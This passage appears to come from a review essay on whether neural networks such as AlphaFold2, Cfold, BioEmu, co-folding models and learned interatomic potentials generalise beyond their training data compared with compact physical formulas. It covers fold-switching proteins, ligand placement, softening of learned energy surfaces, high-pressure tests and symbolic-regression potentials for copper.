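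AlphaFold2 also gives each prediction a confidence score, but the scores were misleading here. About 30% of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither measured structure, and among the highest-ranked predictions the share was almost 70%. When Chakravarty and colleagues used AlphaFold2 to pick the more stable of a protein's two structures, it was right half the time.

They then tried seven proteins whose second structure was not in the training data. Five were distant relatives of RfaH, and the others were an engineered protein called Sa1, which changes its fold with temperature, and a human protein called BCCIPα. After about 280,000 more predictions, they counted one success, on the relative most similar to RfaH. For Sa1, 98.8% of the predictions had one fold and none had the other. Most predictions for BCCIPα had the structure of a sister protein that shares 80% of its sequence, although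 BCCIPα's measured structure is completely different.

Seven proteins are too few to establish that AlphaFold's success rate on new fold switchers fell below 32 in 92, even though it succeeded on only one of them. If the rate were still 35%, AlphaFold would get at most one of the seven right about 23% of the time. Five of the seven also belong to one family, which makes the sample even less informative. BCCIPα may not switch folds, since experimenters have measured it only while bound to another protein.

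### Training on one conformation and testing on the other

Bryant and Noé (2024), in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, designed a larger test. They took proteins with at least two clearly different measured conformations, and put one conformation of each in the training data and the other in the test data. They then trained Cfold, a network similar to AlphaFold2, from scratch. This split gave them 244 unseen conformations, while a search for such proteins outside AlphaFold2's training data had found only 38.

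They measured similarity with the TM-score, which is 1 for identical structures. The two conformations of each protein scored below 0.8 against each other, so a copy of the training conformation could not pass a threshold of 0.8 on the test conformation. For each protein they generated about 100 predictions, mostly by running Cfold on different samples of the related sequences, and kept the best.

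Cfold predicted 81 (52%) of 155 unseen conformations with a score above 0.8. It also predicted 81 of the conformations in its training data that well, so it showed no sign of favouring conformations it had trained on for these proteins. It predicted both conformations that well for 52 proteins.

The 52% covers only the 155 proteins whose overall fold Cfold could predict. The 81 successes are 33% of all 244 proteins. Someone without the measured structure also couldn't have picked the best of the 100 predictions, because Cfold's confidence scores did not distinguish well between conformations.

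Cfold did much worse on larger structural changes. When a protein's two conformations differed by 0.2 to 0.4 in TM-score, it predicted 78 of 138 unseen conformations (57%). It predicted only 3 of the 17 or so that differed by more. Most of the 155 proteins kept their helices and sheets but rearranged them, and only one switched folds.

Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, therefore ran Cfold on eight fold switchers that nobody had tried it on. Seven had a second structure that was missing from Cfold's training data. With the full alignment, Cfold predicted every structure it had trained on and none of the seven others. After up to 4,300 predictions per protein, it had found none of the seven at Bryant and Noé's threshold of 0.8 and one, with good confidence, at a looser threshold of 0.6.

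AlphaFold2 predicts both structures for seven of these eight proteins. It has the same basic design as Cfold, so the difference most likely comes from the training data. AlphaFold2 might have learned more general principles from its larger dataset instead of storing those particular structures. Schafer and Porter doubt this, because OpenFold did almost as well with 10,000 chains as with its full training set, and Cfold had more than 50,000. But that comparison measured accuracy on ordinary proteins, which may take less training data to predict than fold switchers.

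Other evidence for memorization is weaker than it first appears. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold2 only the sequence of RfaH's switching section, without related sequences, and turned off recycling. All 25 predictions were helical, although in experiments this section forms a sheet on its own. They took this as a sign that AlphaFold2 had memorized the helical structure. However, Lee and Porter report that Cfold, which was never trained on RfaH's helical structure, also predicts helices from this sequence alone. Some preference for helices in short sequences like this one could explain both results.

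Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, disagree with the memorization account. They found 12 groups of related sequences from which AlphaFold2 predicted one of the structures of RfaH or of Mad2, another fold switcher, at least half the time. It did so less often after they shuffled the columns, which destroys the correlations between mutations. Lee and Porter ran Cfold on the same 12 groups, and none of its 1,200 predictions matched an experimental structure. These findings can both be right, because AlphaFold2 might need the correlated mutations to retrieve a memorized structure that it could not predict from those correlations alone.

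The three papers that find memorization come from the same laboratory, but Bryant and Noé also found that Cfold did poorly on large conformational changes. Together, the tests suggest that AlphaFold-type networks can often predict an unseen conformation that resembles a known one, but can rarely predict one with a different fold. The networks are also prone to giving a protein the structure of a close relative.

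A user can sometimes exploit this tendency. AlphaFold2 normally predicts only one fold for a variant of Sa1. Lee and Porter describe how it correctly predicted the other fold when researchers paired the variant's sequence with that of a relative that has that fold. This method requires already knowing of a suitable relative.

### BioEmu

Cells contain many copies of each protein, and at any moment these copies are spread over different conformations. Predicting the proportions requires the energy difference between conformations. For two conformations A and B, the ratio is

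p_A/p_B = exp(−ΔG/RT),

where ΔG is the free energy of A minus that of B, R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kcal/mol.

BioEmu, a generative model that Microsoft Research published in *Science* in 2025, predicts a set of conformations in roughly the proportions in which the protein adopts them. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes its training on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion and on measurements of protein stability. BioEmu generates thousands of structures per hour on one graphics processor. Its developers report an accuracy of about 1 kcal/mol for the energy differences between conformations in simulations and for the effect of single mutations on stability.

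By the formula above, an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted ratio by a factor of about 5.4, so two equally common conformations would come out at 84% and 16%. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common conformation from a very rare one, but not to give reliable proportions for two that are similar in energy. The 1 kcal/mol figure comes from test systems of the kinds BioEmu trained on, and its developers warn that it may not hold for others.

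In *BioEmu*, a commentary on the model of the same name, Han, Wu and Zhao are optimistic that methods like it can predict conformational changes. *DyProL* (2026), a paper on how proteins bind DNA and RNA, compares BioEmu with AlphaFlow, another generative model, on two example proteins. BioEmu's structures ranged across the bound and unbound forms, while AlphaFlow's stayed mostly near the bound form. These examples don't show how BioEmu does on unfamiliar proteins, and neither Chakravarty and colleagues nor Schafer and Porter tested it on fold switchers.

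Like the climate network trained on SHiELD's output, BioEmu learned from simulations of known physics, which supplied much of its training data. It can therefore learn about conformations that no experiment has captured, but it may also reproduce the simulations' errors.

### Where a drug binds

A ligand is a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to a protein. Here a fairly legible rival to the black box exists. Docking programs try many positions for a ligand in a pocket of the protein and score each with a formula. The widely used AutoDock Vina scores a position roughly as

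(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ + w₅S₅) / (1 + w₆N).

Each S sums one kind of interaction over pairs of atoms. Two of these terms reward closeness, one penalizes overlap, one rewards contact between water-repelling parts, and one rewards hydrogen bonds. N is the number of rotatable bonds in the ligand. Vina's developers fitted the six weights to known complexes, so the formula is empirical, though its terms have a physical motivation. A chemist can read it, although a computer has to search for the ligand's best position.

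AlphaFold3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the protein and the ligand together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, compare published results on PoseBusters, a standard benchmark. Given the binding site, AlphaFold3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position (1 ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) in over 93% of cases, compared with about 60% for Vina. Vina is more legible but was much less accurate. However, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters closely resemble something in the training data, so the comparison mostly covers familiar cases.

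Masters and colleagues tested whether co-folding models respond to the forces that hold a ligand in place. They altered the binding site so that the ligand should no longer fit, in three ways:

- They replaced every amino acid in the site with glycine, the smallest one, which removes nearly all the groups that held the ligand.
- They replaced each with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
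- They replaced each with an amino acid of very different shape and chemistry.

The first example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. All four models still placed ATP the same way after the change to glycine. With 11 phenylalanines packed into the site, some models moved ATP partly out, but two left it entirely inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the models made the same mistake with a complex that wasn't in it, MEK1 with an inhibitor.

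They then applied the changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among its high-confidence predictions, AlphaFold3 had placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the original proteins. After the changes, it still placed between 42% and 52% in the original position, depending on the type of change. It thus moved many of the ligands, but left more than half of those it had placed correctly where they were.

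Nobody measured whether the ligands bind to the altered proteins, so the expected answer comes from chemical reasoning. That reasoning is very strong for a pocket full of phenylalanine, but less certain for glycine, which leaves an empty pocket where a ligand might still sit loosely. Co-folding models also always return a complex, so their output can indicate that a ligand does not bind only by placing it elsewhere or by showing lower confidence.

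The models did react to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time, which made it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group, and AlphaFold3 moved it out gradually. Boltz-1 still placed it near the original site after the last methyl group.

### Accuracy against similarity

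Škrinjar and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on distance from the training data, which is close to plotting E_B(d). Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff of the four co-folding models they compared.

The similarity score compares each new complex with the most similar one in the training data. It is the overlap between the two ligands in shape and chemistry, multiplied by the share of the new pocket that has a counterpart in the old one. For example, a 60% ligand overlap and an 80% pocket match give a similarity of 48. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein were also accurate.

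All four models succeeded much less often as similarity to the training data fell. The pattern held when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each cluster of similar ones, and when they took the best of 25 predictions instead of the one the model ranked first. The models did somewhat better at low similarity on ligands with many close analogues in the training data, such as common cofactors. Excluding these ligands made the decline closer to a straight line.

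The proteins were mostly familiar. Even at similarities between 30 and 40, the closest training complex shared on average over 60% of the protein's sequence and 80% of the pocket. The models usually found the right pocket and predicted its structure fairly well but placed the ligand in it incorrectly, so the difficult cases were new ways of binding in known pockets. This fits the difference between new folds and new ligands, because correlated mutations from a protein's evolution give clues to its shape, while a newly made drug has no comparable record.

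More training data brought more complexes within the training regime but did not improve predictions outside it. Boltz-2, a newer model, was trained on almost two more years of structures, over 25,000 in all. This gave more of the test complexes close relatives in the training data, but at the same level of similarity to that data, Boltz-2 did no better than its predecessor.

Škrinjar and colleagues also ran a physics-based docking program, Glide, on a subset of 727 complexes. The first and easiest task was to put each ligand back into the protein structure measured with that ligand in place. Glide's success rate hardly depended on similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar complexes are not physically harder.

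Glide's steady accuracy beside AlphaFold3's decline looks like the reversal that the claim predicts, but Glide was given the correct shape and location of the pocket, which AlphaFold3 had to predict from the sequence. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave Glide the protein structure and pocket that AlphaFold3 had predicted, its success also fell as complexes became less similar to the training data, and on familiar complexes it did worse than AlphaFold3 alone. Small errors in the pocket are enough to make rigid docking fail. A third method copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusted it to remove overlaps. It did nearly as well as AlphaFold3 on familiar complexes, at least by the 2 Å criterion, and about as well as docking on unfamiliar ones.

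Škrinjar and colleagues say this is not a head-to-head comparison. Each method started with different information, and they used the measured structure to pick the best of 25 predictions. They think an experienced chemist could get closer to the ideal result by preparing each protein carefully. That would be an advantage of a method one can understand and adjust, but they didn't test it.

Docking into predicted structures may also be more useful than these results suggest. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites tests in which researchers searched for new ligands by docking into AlphaFold2's structures, and reports that they found ligands similar in number and quality to those found with measured structures. The two results don't conflict, because finding a molecule that binds is a different task from predicting exactly how it binds.

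### No short law from sequence to structure

Vina's formula needs a protein structure as input, and nobody has a short formula that gives the structure from a sequence. A protein tends to settle in the arrangement with the lowest free energy, but applying this simple principle means comparing an enormous number of possible arrangements of thousands of atoms, surrounded by water.

Molecular dynamics, a physics-based simulation method like those used for weather, is the closest thing to an interpretable alternative to these predictors. It calculates the force on every atom from a force field, a formula that treats bonds as springs and adds terms for attraction, repulsion and electric charge. It then moves the atoms according to Newton's laws. A chemist can understand each term, but the constants fill long tables, and chemists have to run the simulation to find the protein's shape.

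Molecular dynamics can sometimes find the structure of a small protein from known physics, without examples of similar folds. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids on a computer built for the purpose, and the chains folded repeatedly into structures close to the measured ones. The researchers had, however, tuned parts of their force field to experiments.

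Larger proteins and slower changes cost far more. Each step covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* (2026) puts the number of steps needed for motions that last between a microsecond and a millisecond at 10⁹ to 10¹². At a thousand steps per second, 10¹² steps would take about 32 years. The force field can also be wrong. Some older ones favoured helices too strongly and others favoured sheets, and a small error per amino acid adds up over a long chain. (Learned force fields have errors of their own.)

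Fold switchers are difficult for simulation too. *Fold-switching proteins* (2025) says molecular dynamics takes too much computation to model even a single switch unless researchers already know both structures. Lee and Porter report that it has had some success, but only under that condition. In a comparison with AlphaFold, the simulator would therefore be given the structures it was supposed to predict.

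Chakravarty and colleagues compared AlphaFold with simulation for one fold switcher, the bacterial enzyme PimA. Accelerated simulations that agreed with laboratory measurements had revealed two stable structures and two intermediates. AF-cluster's roughly 1,400 predictions included both stable structures, but only 0.2% resembled the rarer one, and none resembled either intermediate. The simulations therefore gave information that AlphaFold missed, but this comparison covers a single protein, and experiments had helped to establish which states to look for.

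No compact law predicts protein structure from sequence, and nobody has run a simulator and AlphaFold on the same set of unfamiliar proteins from the same starting information. AlphaFold's failures on fold switchers therefore don't show that a law would do better. AlphaFold has also done well enough on new folds that it would be hard for any future law to beat.

RNA may allow a fairer test. Like a protein, an RNA molecule is a chain that folds up, but a list of which units pair with each other describes much of its structure. Physics-based programs predict the pairs by adding up measured energies for small pieces of the structure, which a person can check in a table. *Sequence similarity governs generalizability of de novo deep learning models* (2023) trained networks of several sizes on RNA sequences and tested them on a random sample from the same collection. The largest network scored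 about 0.985 out of 1, far above the physics-based programs. As the title indicates, how well such networks generalize depends on how similar the new sequences are to the training sequences. Scoring the energy tables and the networks on the same dissimilar sequences, with only the sequence as input, would measure G(d) directly.

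## Learned interatomic potentials far from their training structures

Physicists know the exact law for atoms and electrons, whereas no compact law predicts a protein's structure. Simulations of materials can therefore test formulas and neural networks more directly than protein structure prediction can. An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of a set of atoms from their positions, and therefore also the force on each atom. Some potentials are short formulas and others are large neural networks, but both take the same input and predict the same quantities. For almost any small arrangement of atoms, however unusual, researchers can run a quantum-mechanical calculation and see which potential comes closer to the result.

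### An exact law that costs too much to solve

Leaving aside relativity, which matters mainly for heavy elements, the exact law is the Schrödinger equation,

Hψ = Eψ.

Here E is the energy, ψ is the wave function, which describes all the electrons at once, and H stands for the particles' motion and the electric forces between them. The equation fits on one line and has no constants to tune, but the wave function of n electrons depends on 3n coordinates. A copper atom has 29 electrons, so a table of its wave function with only ten points per coordinate would need 10⁸⁷ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A compact, readable and correct law can be useless for prediction until somebody finds an approximation that is practical to compute.

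The usual approximation is density-functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of the electrons, a function of just three coordinates. DFT has errors, and its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. Studying how a metal melts or cracks can take thousands or millions of atoms, far too many for DFT.

Interatomic potentials fill this gap. Mishin (2021), in *Machine-learning interatomic potentials for materials science*, contrasts two kinds. Traditional potentials are formulas that people derived from physical insight into chemical bonds, while learned potentials interpolate between a large number of quantum-mechanical results. Most learned potentials write the energy as a sum over atoms,

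E = Σ Eᵢ, with the force on atom i given by Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the atom's position and Eᵢ depends on which other atoms lie within a few ångströms and where they are. A neural network computes Eᵢ, and training adjusts its parameters until the energies and forces match DFT calculations. "Universal" potentials learn from up to a hundred million structures and cover most of the periodic table.

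### How a simulation leaves its data

A molecular-dynamics simulation advances by about a femtosecond per step, so ten picoseconds take around 10,000 steps. A slightly wrong force moves the atoms to a slightly wrong arrangement. This is usually harmless, since atomic motion is chaotic and even two simulations with the exact law would soon differ in detail. It becomes a problem when the new arrangement is less like the training data, because force errors tend to be larger there and the next step can lead even further away. With a correct potential, a strained arrangement has a high energy and the forces push the atoms back. If the learned energy is too low, these forces are too weak or point the wrong way.

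Simulations also drift towards arrangements whose energies the potential underestimates. As with protein conformations, an arrangement with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−E/k_BT), so lower-energy arrangements are more common. Energies at this scale are measured in electronvolts (eV), and breaking a chemical bond typically takes a few eV. At 300 K, an arrangement whose energy is 0.3 eV too low appears about 100,000 times too often. The average error on a fixed set of test structures reveals little about this effect, because those structures were not chosen for having underestimated energies.

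For years, developers mostly ranked learned potentials by their average prediction error. *Forces are not Enough* (Fu et al., 2022) argued for also running simulations with the potentials and judging the results.

### Two atoms pushed together

*Nutmeg and SPICE* (2024), a paper on potentials for biological molecules, describes a common gap in the training data. Two atoms on top of each other should have an extremely high energy, so realistic structures never contain them, and a network trained only on realistic structures cannot learn that the energy is high.

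The Lennard-Jones formula shows what can go wrong. It gives the energy of two atoms, such as argon atoms, at a distance r:

V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶].

The first term is a repulsion and the second an attraction. The energy is zero at r = σ, and its lowest value is −ε. Suppose a network has learned this curve perfectly down to 0.95σ and continues from there in a straight line, as ReLU networks eventually do. The energy is 1.96ε at 0.95σ, and along the line it rises by 59ε for every σ the atoms move closer.

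| Distance | Formula | Straight line from 0.95σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95σ | 2.0ε | 2.0ε |
| 0.90σ | 6.6ε | 4.9ε |
| 0.80σ | 43ε | 11ε |
| 0.50σ | 16,128ε | 29ε |
| 0 | infinite | 58ε |

If two atoms collide head-on with an energy of 60ε, the formula predicts that they stop 0.78σ apart, while the straight line predicts that they pass through each other. The straight line does even worse under steady pressure, because its repulsive force stays at 59ε/σ however close the atoms come. The formula's force is already about 760ε/σ at 0.80σ. If the surroundings squeeze the pair harder than 59ε/σ, the straight line predicts that the atoms collapse together.

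The Lennard-Jones formula keeps the atoms apart at these distances, but its energies are also badly wrong. Theory supports the sixth power in the attraction, but the twelfth power in the repulsion is mostly a convenience, because it is the square of the sixth. At half of σ, the formula gives two argon atoms an energy of about 200 eV. The Ziegler–Biersack–Littmark (ZBL) formula, which physicists developed for violent collisions between atoms, gives about 8 eV. *Insights Into Radiation Damage in YBa2Cu3O7-δ From Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), a study of a superconductor, found that for most pairs of elements ZBL differs from more complete quantum calculations at energies between 10 and 100 eV. Even so, ZBL is very unlikely to be wrong by the factor of 25 that separates the two formulas here.

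At short range, developers often want only to prevent a breakdown. Many now add the ZBL repulsion formula to a learned potential, and *Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials* (2025) calls the formula's constants, and even its form, "not particularly critical" for this purpose. Traditional potentials can also need extra repulsion. *Comprehensive study of massively overlapping cascades in common elemental metals* (2026) reports that researchers had to "harden" every traditional potential in the study this way for simulations of radiation damage.

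### Energy surfaces that are too soft

Learned potentials also go wrong in less extreme conditions. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three universal potentials: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. The training data came mainly from DFT runs in which a structure settles into a nearby energy minimum, so most examples have low energies and small forces. The tests covered several situations that such data represent poorly:

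- Surfaces. The potentials underestimated the energies of nearly all 147 surfaces.
- Moving ions. An ion that moves through a crystal has to cross an energy barrier. On 470 paths for magnesium ions, the average error in the barrier was 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet, and most barriers were too low. By the formula above, a barrier 0.3 eV too low makes an ion hop about 100,000 times too often at room temperature.
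- Vibrations. The highest vibration frequency was too low in more than 90% of 229 materials.
- Hot structures. For each of 1,000 compounds, the researchers took ten high-energy arrangements from a simulation at 1,000 K and plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 would mean no systematic error. It was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds with all three potentials.

Deng and colleagues call this softening, because the learned energy surface has hills that are too low and valleys that are too shallow. They blame the shortage of high-energy structures in the training data. That explains the barriers well but is a less obvious explanation for the vibrations, because a vibration frequency depends on how steeply the energy rises next to the minimum, where the training data should be densest.

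Softening is fairly easy to correct because the errors mostly go in the same direction. If every force in a material is 20% too small, multiplying them all by 1.25 corrects them. Deng and colleagues found that a linear correction based on a single extra DFT calculation removed much of the softening. So a large part of the black box's error far from its training data was a simple bias that could be corrected without a different kind of model.

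### How unfamiliar is "out of distribution"?

*Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields* (Kreiman and Krishnapriyan, 2025) examines three ways in which a structure can differ from the training data. It can contain different elements or a different number of atoms, the forces on its atoms can be larger, or its atoms can have a different pattern of neighbours. For example, a network trained mostly on flat molecules might have to predict the forces in a tetrahedral one.

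Kreiman and Krishnapriyan tested four of the largest open models, with between 4.7 million and 240 million parameters. The models' force errors were 2 to 10 times larger on unfamiliar structures. The two largest had each trained on more than 100 million structures, and Kreiman and Krishnapriyan conclude that adding more data of the same kind doesn't help.

These results are weaker evidence about extrapolation than they seem. A structure counted as out of distribution if its force, size or neighbour pattern was more than one standard deviation from the training average. If forces followed a bell curve, about a third of the training structures would be out of distribution by this rule. The team tested MACE-MP on the structures it had trained on, because its developers had held none back. Its errors still grew with the size of the forces, which shows a poor fit to rare training examples rather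 than a failure to extrapolate. Absolute errors also tend to be larger when forces are larger.

The networks may be able to generalise better than their usual training allows. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan cut the errors substantially without new quantum calculations. For instance, they changed the distance within which atoms count as neighbours, so that an unfamiliar molecule looked more like the training examples.

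### Under pressure

High pressure is a much better test, because nearly all the older training data come from structures at normal pressure. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found that universal potentials became considerably less accurate as pressure rose from 0 to 150 gigapascals (GPa). One gigapascal is about 10,000 atmospheres, and 150 GPa is slightly more than the pressure at the bottom of the earth's mantle. They traced the decline to the training data and reduced it by training the models further on compressed structures.

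In October 2026 an overlapping team published a larger test. De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, compared five published potentials with two versions of their own, Tuga-FF. The test has about 48,000 structures at six pressures. Each potential moves the atoms and resizes the crystal to minimize the enthalpy,

H = E + PV,

where P is the pressure and V the volume. At 150 GPa, shrinking by one cubic ångström saves 0.94 eV, so a potential with too little repulsion will shrink the crystal far too much.

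| Potential | Mean error, normal pressure | Mean error, 150 GPa | Median error, 150 GPa | Volume error, 150 GPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuga-FF, with compressed structures | 14 | 21 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Tuga-FF, without them | 14 | 69 | 43 | 0.8% |
| MACE | 37 | 1,937 | 202 | 3.9% |
| TensorNet | 43 | 4,976 | 6,392 | 31% |
| CHGNet | 47 | 570 | 334 | 8.2% |
| M3GNet | 50 | 381 | 261 | 5.0% |
| QET | 62 | 3,136 | 356 | 25% |

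*Results from De Breuck and colleagues. Energy errors are in thousandths of an eV per atom. The errors at normal pressure concern a compound's stability relative to competing compounds, and those at 150 GPa concern its enthalpy.*

At 25 GPa the five published potentials had similar errors, between 56 and 68, but at 150 GPa their mean errors differed by a factor of 13. TensorNet and QET failed in the same way as the straight line in the Lennard-Jones example. Their repulsion was too soft, so crystals collapsed. MACE kept the volume nearly right but sometimes predicted an extremely inaccurate energy. A few such cases caused its large mean error, while its median error was the lowest of the five. M3GNet had the lowest mean error at 150 GPa, although it was one of the least accurate at normal pressure.

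The starting structures were already within about 2% of the correct volume. At every pressure, a potential that left them unchanged would have had a smaller volume error than any of the five published potentials.

De Breuck and colleagues conclude that the problem is a lack of relevant training data, not the design of the networks. Their two versions of Tuga-FF partly support this. They have the same design and accuracy at normal pressure, but the one trained on compressed structures, among other additions, had less than a third of the other's error at 150 GPa. However, even the version without those structures was far more accurate than all five published potentials. That must be due to Tuga-FF's design, its much larger set of consistent training data, or both. MACE had trained on the same large general dataset as Tuga-FF before its final training, so that dataset alone can't be the reason.

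Learned potentials also handled pressure worse than a new crystal structure in *Machine-learning interatomic potentials from a users perspective* (2025). Nearly all the potentials it compared predicted the energies of an unfamiliar family of alloy structures well. But when the training data contained no high-pressure structures, five of the methods failed in simulations under pressure, with atoms flying out of the simulated box or the computer running out of memory. The unfamiliar alloys probably combined local atomic arrangements already in the training data, whereas compression brings atoms closer together than in any training example.

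None of these tests included a compact potential, so they measure E_B(d) but not G(d).

### Stable is not the same as accurate

The public benchmark *MLIP Arena* (2025) includes simulations under extreme conditions. *Atoms that Matter* (2026) uses and describes one of them, in which each potential simulates 80 random mixtures for 10 picoseconds while the temperature rises from 300 to 3,000 K and the pressure from 0 to 500 GPa. A run fails if the simulated box collapses or explodes, or if the forces or temperature grow out of control. Running out of memory also counts as a failure, because atoms in a collapsed box have an enormous number of neighbours.

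A potential needs very little accuracy to survive this kind of test. *MP-ALOE* (2025) reports that a potential trained on its new dataset completed twice as many simulation steps at pressures up to 500 GPa as one trained on an older dataset. In that paper's heating test, a moment of the simulation counts as valid if the energy is within 100 eV per atom of its starting value and no atom has more than 100 eV of kinetic energy. Separating a solid into atoms takes less than 10 eV per atom, so a potential could pass with badly wrong energies. A crude formula with strong repulsion between atoms would probably do well.

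Good accuracy on test structures doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Melt–Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used universal potentials to simulate melting a material and cooling it quickly, which is how researchers model glasses. The correct density was about 10 g/cm³, but with every potential the material swelled until its density was between 1 and 4 g/cm³. Potentials that gave accurate energies and forces could still fail because they didn't respond correctly to changes in volume. One remedy was to hold the volume fixed during cooling and release it afterwards, which kept the simulation away from the swollen states. Over 30 materials, this cut the average density error from 2.46 to 0.35 g/cm³ without changing the networks.

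Potentials that are easy to interpret can also be unstable in simulations. *Benchmarking of Fast and Interpretable UF Machine Learning Potentials* (2026) tests potentials built from simple curves that a person can plot and inspect. For germanium, the energies and forces were fairly accurate, but the researchers could not produce a potential stable enough to simulate melting. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems* (2025), Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues found that potentials with smoother energy surfaces did not necessarily have more accurate energies.

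### Compact potentials on unfamiliar structures

Materials scientists often say that traditional formulas transfer better to new situations. *Systematic Atomic Structure Datasets for Machine Learning Potentials* (2022), a study of magnesium, makes the weaker claim that most traditional potentials, unlike most learned ones, are at least well behaved on structures they were not fitted to. But the study's own learned potentials, which were trained on a deliberately broad set of structures, described crystal defects well without having trained on any. Robredo-Magro, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist machine-learned interatomic potentials can predict complex structural behaviors accurately*, argue that even very small training sets can be enough.

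Well-behaved formulas can also be very inaccurate. The Sutton–Chen potential, a traditional formula for metals, gives each atom the energy

Eᵢ = Σ a/r⁹ − √(Σ b/r⁶),

where the sums run over neighbouring atoms at distances r, and a and b are constants. Its repulsion always wins at short range, so atoms can't collapse together. Varughese, Loeffler and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Interpretable Interatomic Potentials via Symbolic Regression and Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with DFT for copper. Its average error was 0.039 eV per atom near equilibrium and 1.5 eV on the highest-energy structures, almost 40 times as much. They then used symbolic regression to find two longer formulas. The better one reduced the force error on the highest-energy structures from 16.5 to 0.7 eV/Å, but those structures were in its training data, so this was a better fit and not better extrapolation.

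The best evidence for a discovered formula comes from Hernandez, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Fast, accurate, and transferable many-body interatomic potentials by symbolic regression*. Their program builds formulas from arithmetic operations, powers and sums over neighbours, and looks for ones that are accurate, short and fast to compute. One result for copper, called GP1, is

Eᵢ = Σ (r^(10.21 − 5.47r) − 0.21^r) f(r) + 0.97 / Σ 0.33^r f(r),

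with r in ångströms and energies in eV. The function f(r) fades the interaction out between 3 and 5 Å.

GP1 was trained on only 75 snapshots of 32 atoms in solid or liquid copper, none of which included a surface. It still predicted the energies of the three main copper surfaces to within 8%. Traditional potentials of the same general type, also fitted to quantum calculations, predicted energies 40% to 50% too low. Hernandez and colleagues attribute GP1's accuracy to the formula's simplicity and to having restricted the search to forms resembling known physics.

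The study also compared the GP1 formula with a neural network from another group. The network was about as good on many properties of bulk copper and much better on surfaces. But its 554,187 training environments included tens of thousands of surface and cluster structures, while GP1's 2,400 included no surfaces. Neither this study nor its successor trained a network on the same few structures as the formula, so they don't give a value for G(d).

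The successor, *Generalizability of Functional Forms for Interatomic Potential Models Discovered by Symbolic Regression* (Hernandez and Mueller, 2022), used the same approach to find formulas for eight metals and compared them with a traditional formula about four times as long, fitted to the same data. The new and traditional formulas were similarly accurate on the energies, forces and stresses they were fitted to, but averaged over a wider set of properties, the traditional formula's error was about 1.4 times that of the new ones. This is only modest evidence for short formulas over long ones, because the new formulas were more accurate in just 88 to 93 of 168 individual comparisons, and the researchers had used one of the tested properties, stiffness, to help choose them. The new formulas also did much worse on gold, platinum, rhodium and iridium, possibly because they ignore the angles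 between bonds.

Fitting the constants of the older copper formulas more thoroughly made the formulas slightly more accurate on structures like the training data but, on average, less accurate on other properties. The exponential fitted to the radiation data behaved the same way.

In the 2022 paper, the new formulas predicted the energy needed to remove an atom from the crystal more accurately than DFT, which had supplied all their training data. Their predictions were on average 0.06 eV from the nearest experimental value, compared with 0.21 eV for DFT. Hernandez and Mueller suggest that DFT makes an error at surfaces and around missing atoms, and that the formulas never learned it because their training data included no surfaces or missing atoms, but the closer match with experiment may also be luck.

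Some of the discovered formulas also lack proper repulsion at short range. In GP1, the repulsive term r^(10.21 − 5.47r) reaches a maximum of about 2.4 eV at 1.4 Å and then falls to zero as the atoms come together. Neighbours in solid copper are about 2.6 Å apart, so this rarely matters in ordinary simulations, but in a violent collision the term would start to pull the atoms together. The formulas that Varughese and colleagues print are worse, since their energy goes to minus infinity as two atoms meet. The repulsion grows without limit in six of the eight new formulas from 2022, but not in those for palladium and platinum.

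The training data probably explain GP1's gap. When Hernandez and colleagues tested their program on data generated by the Lennard-Jones and Sutton–Chen formulas, they included snapshots at 20,000 K, where atoms collide hard, and the program recovered the correct repulsion. Their copper data stopped at 1,400 K, so the program, like the networks, had no close collisions to learn from. A reader can find the gap by setting r to zero in the formula. Finding a similar gap in a network takes only a little more work. *MLIP Arena* routinely checks for one by plotting the energy of two atoms against their distance for elements across the periodic table.

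## Is it legibility or built-in physics that carries over?

A compact law that works outside its training data is usually both readable and consistent in form with known physics, so its success doesn't show which property helped.

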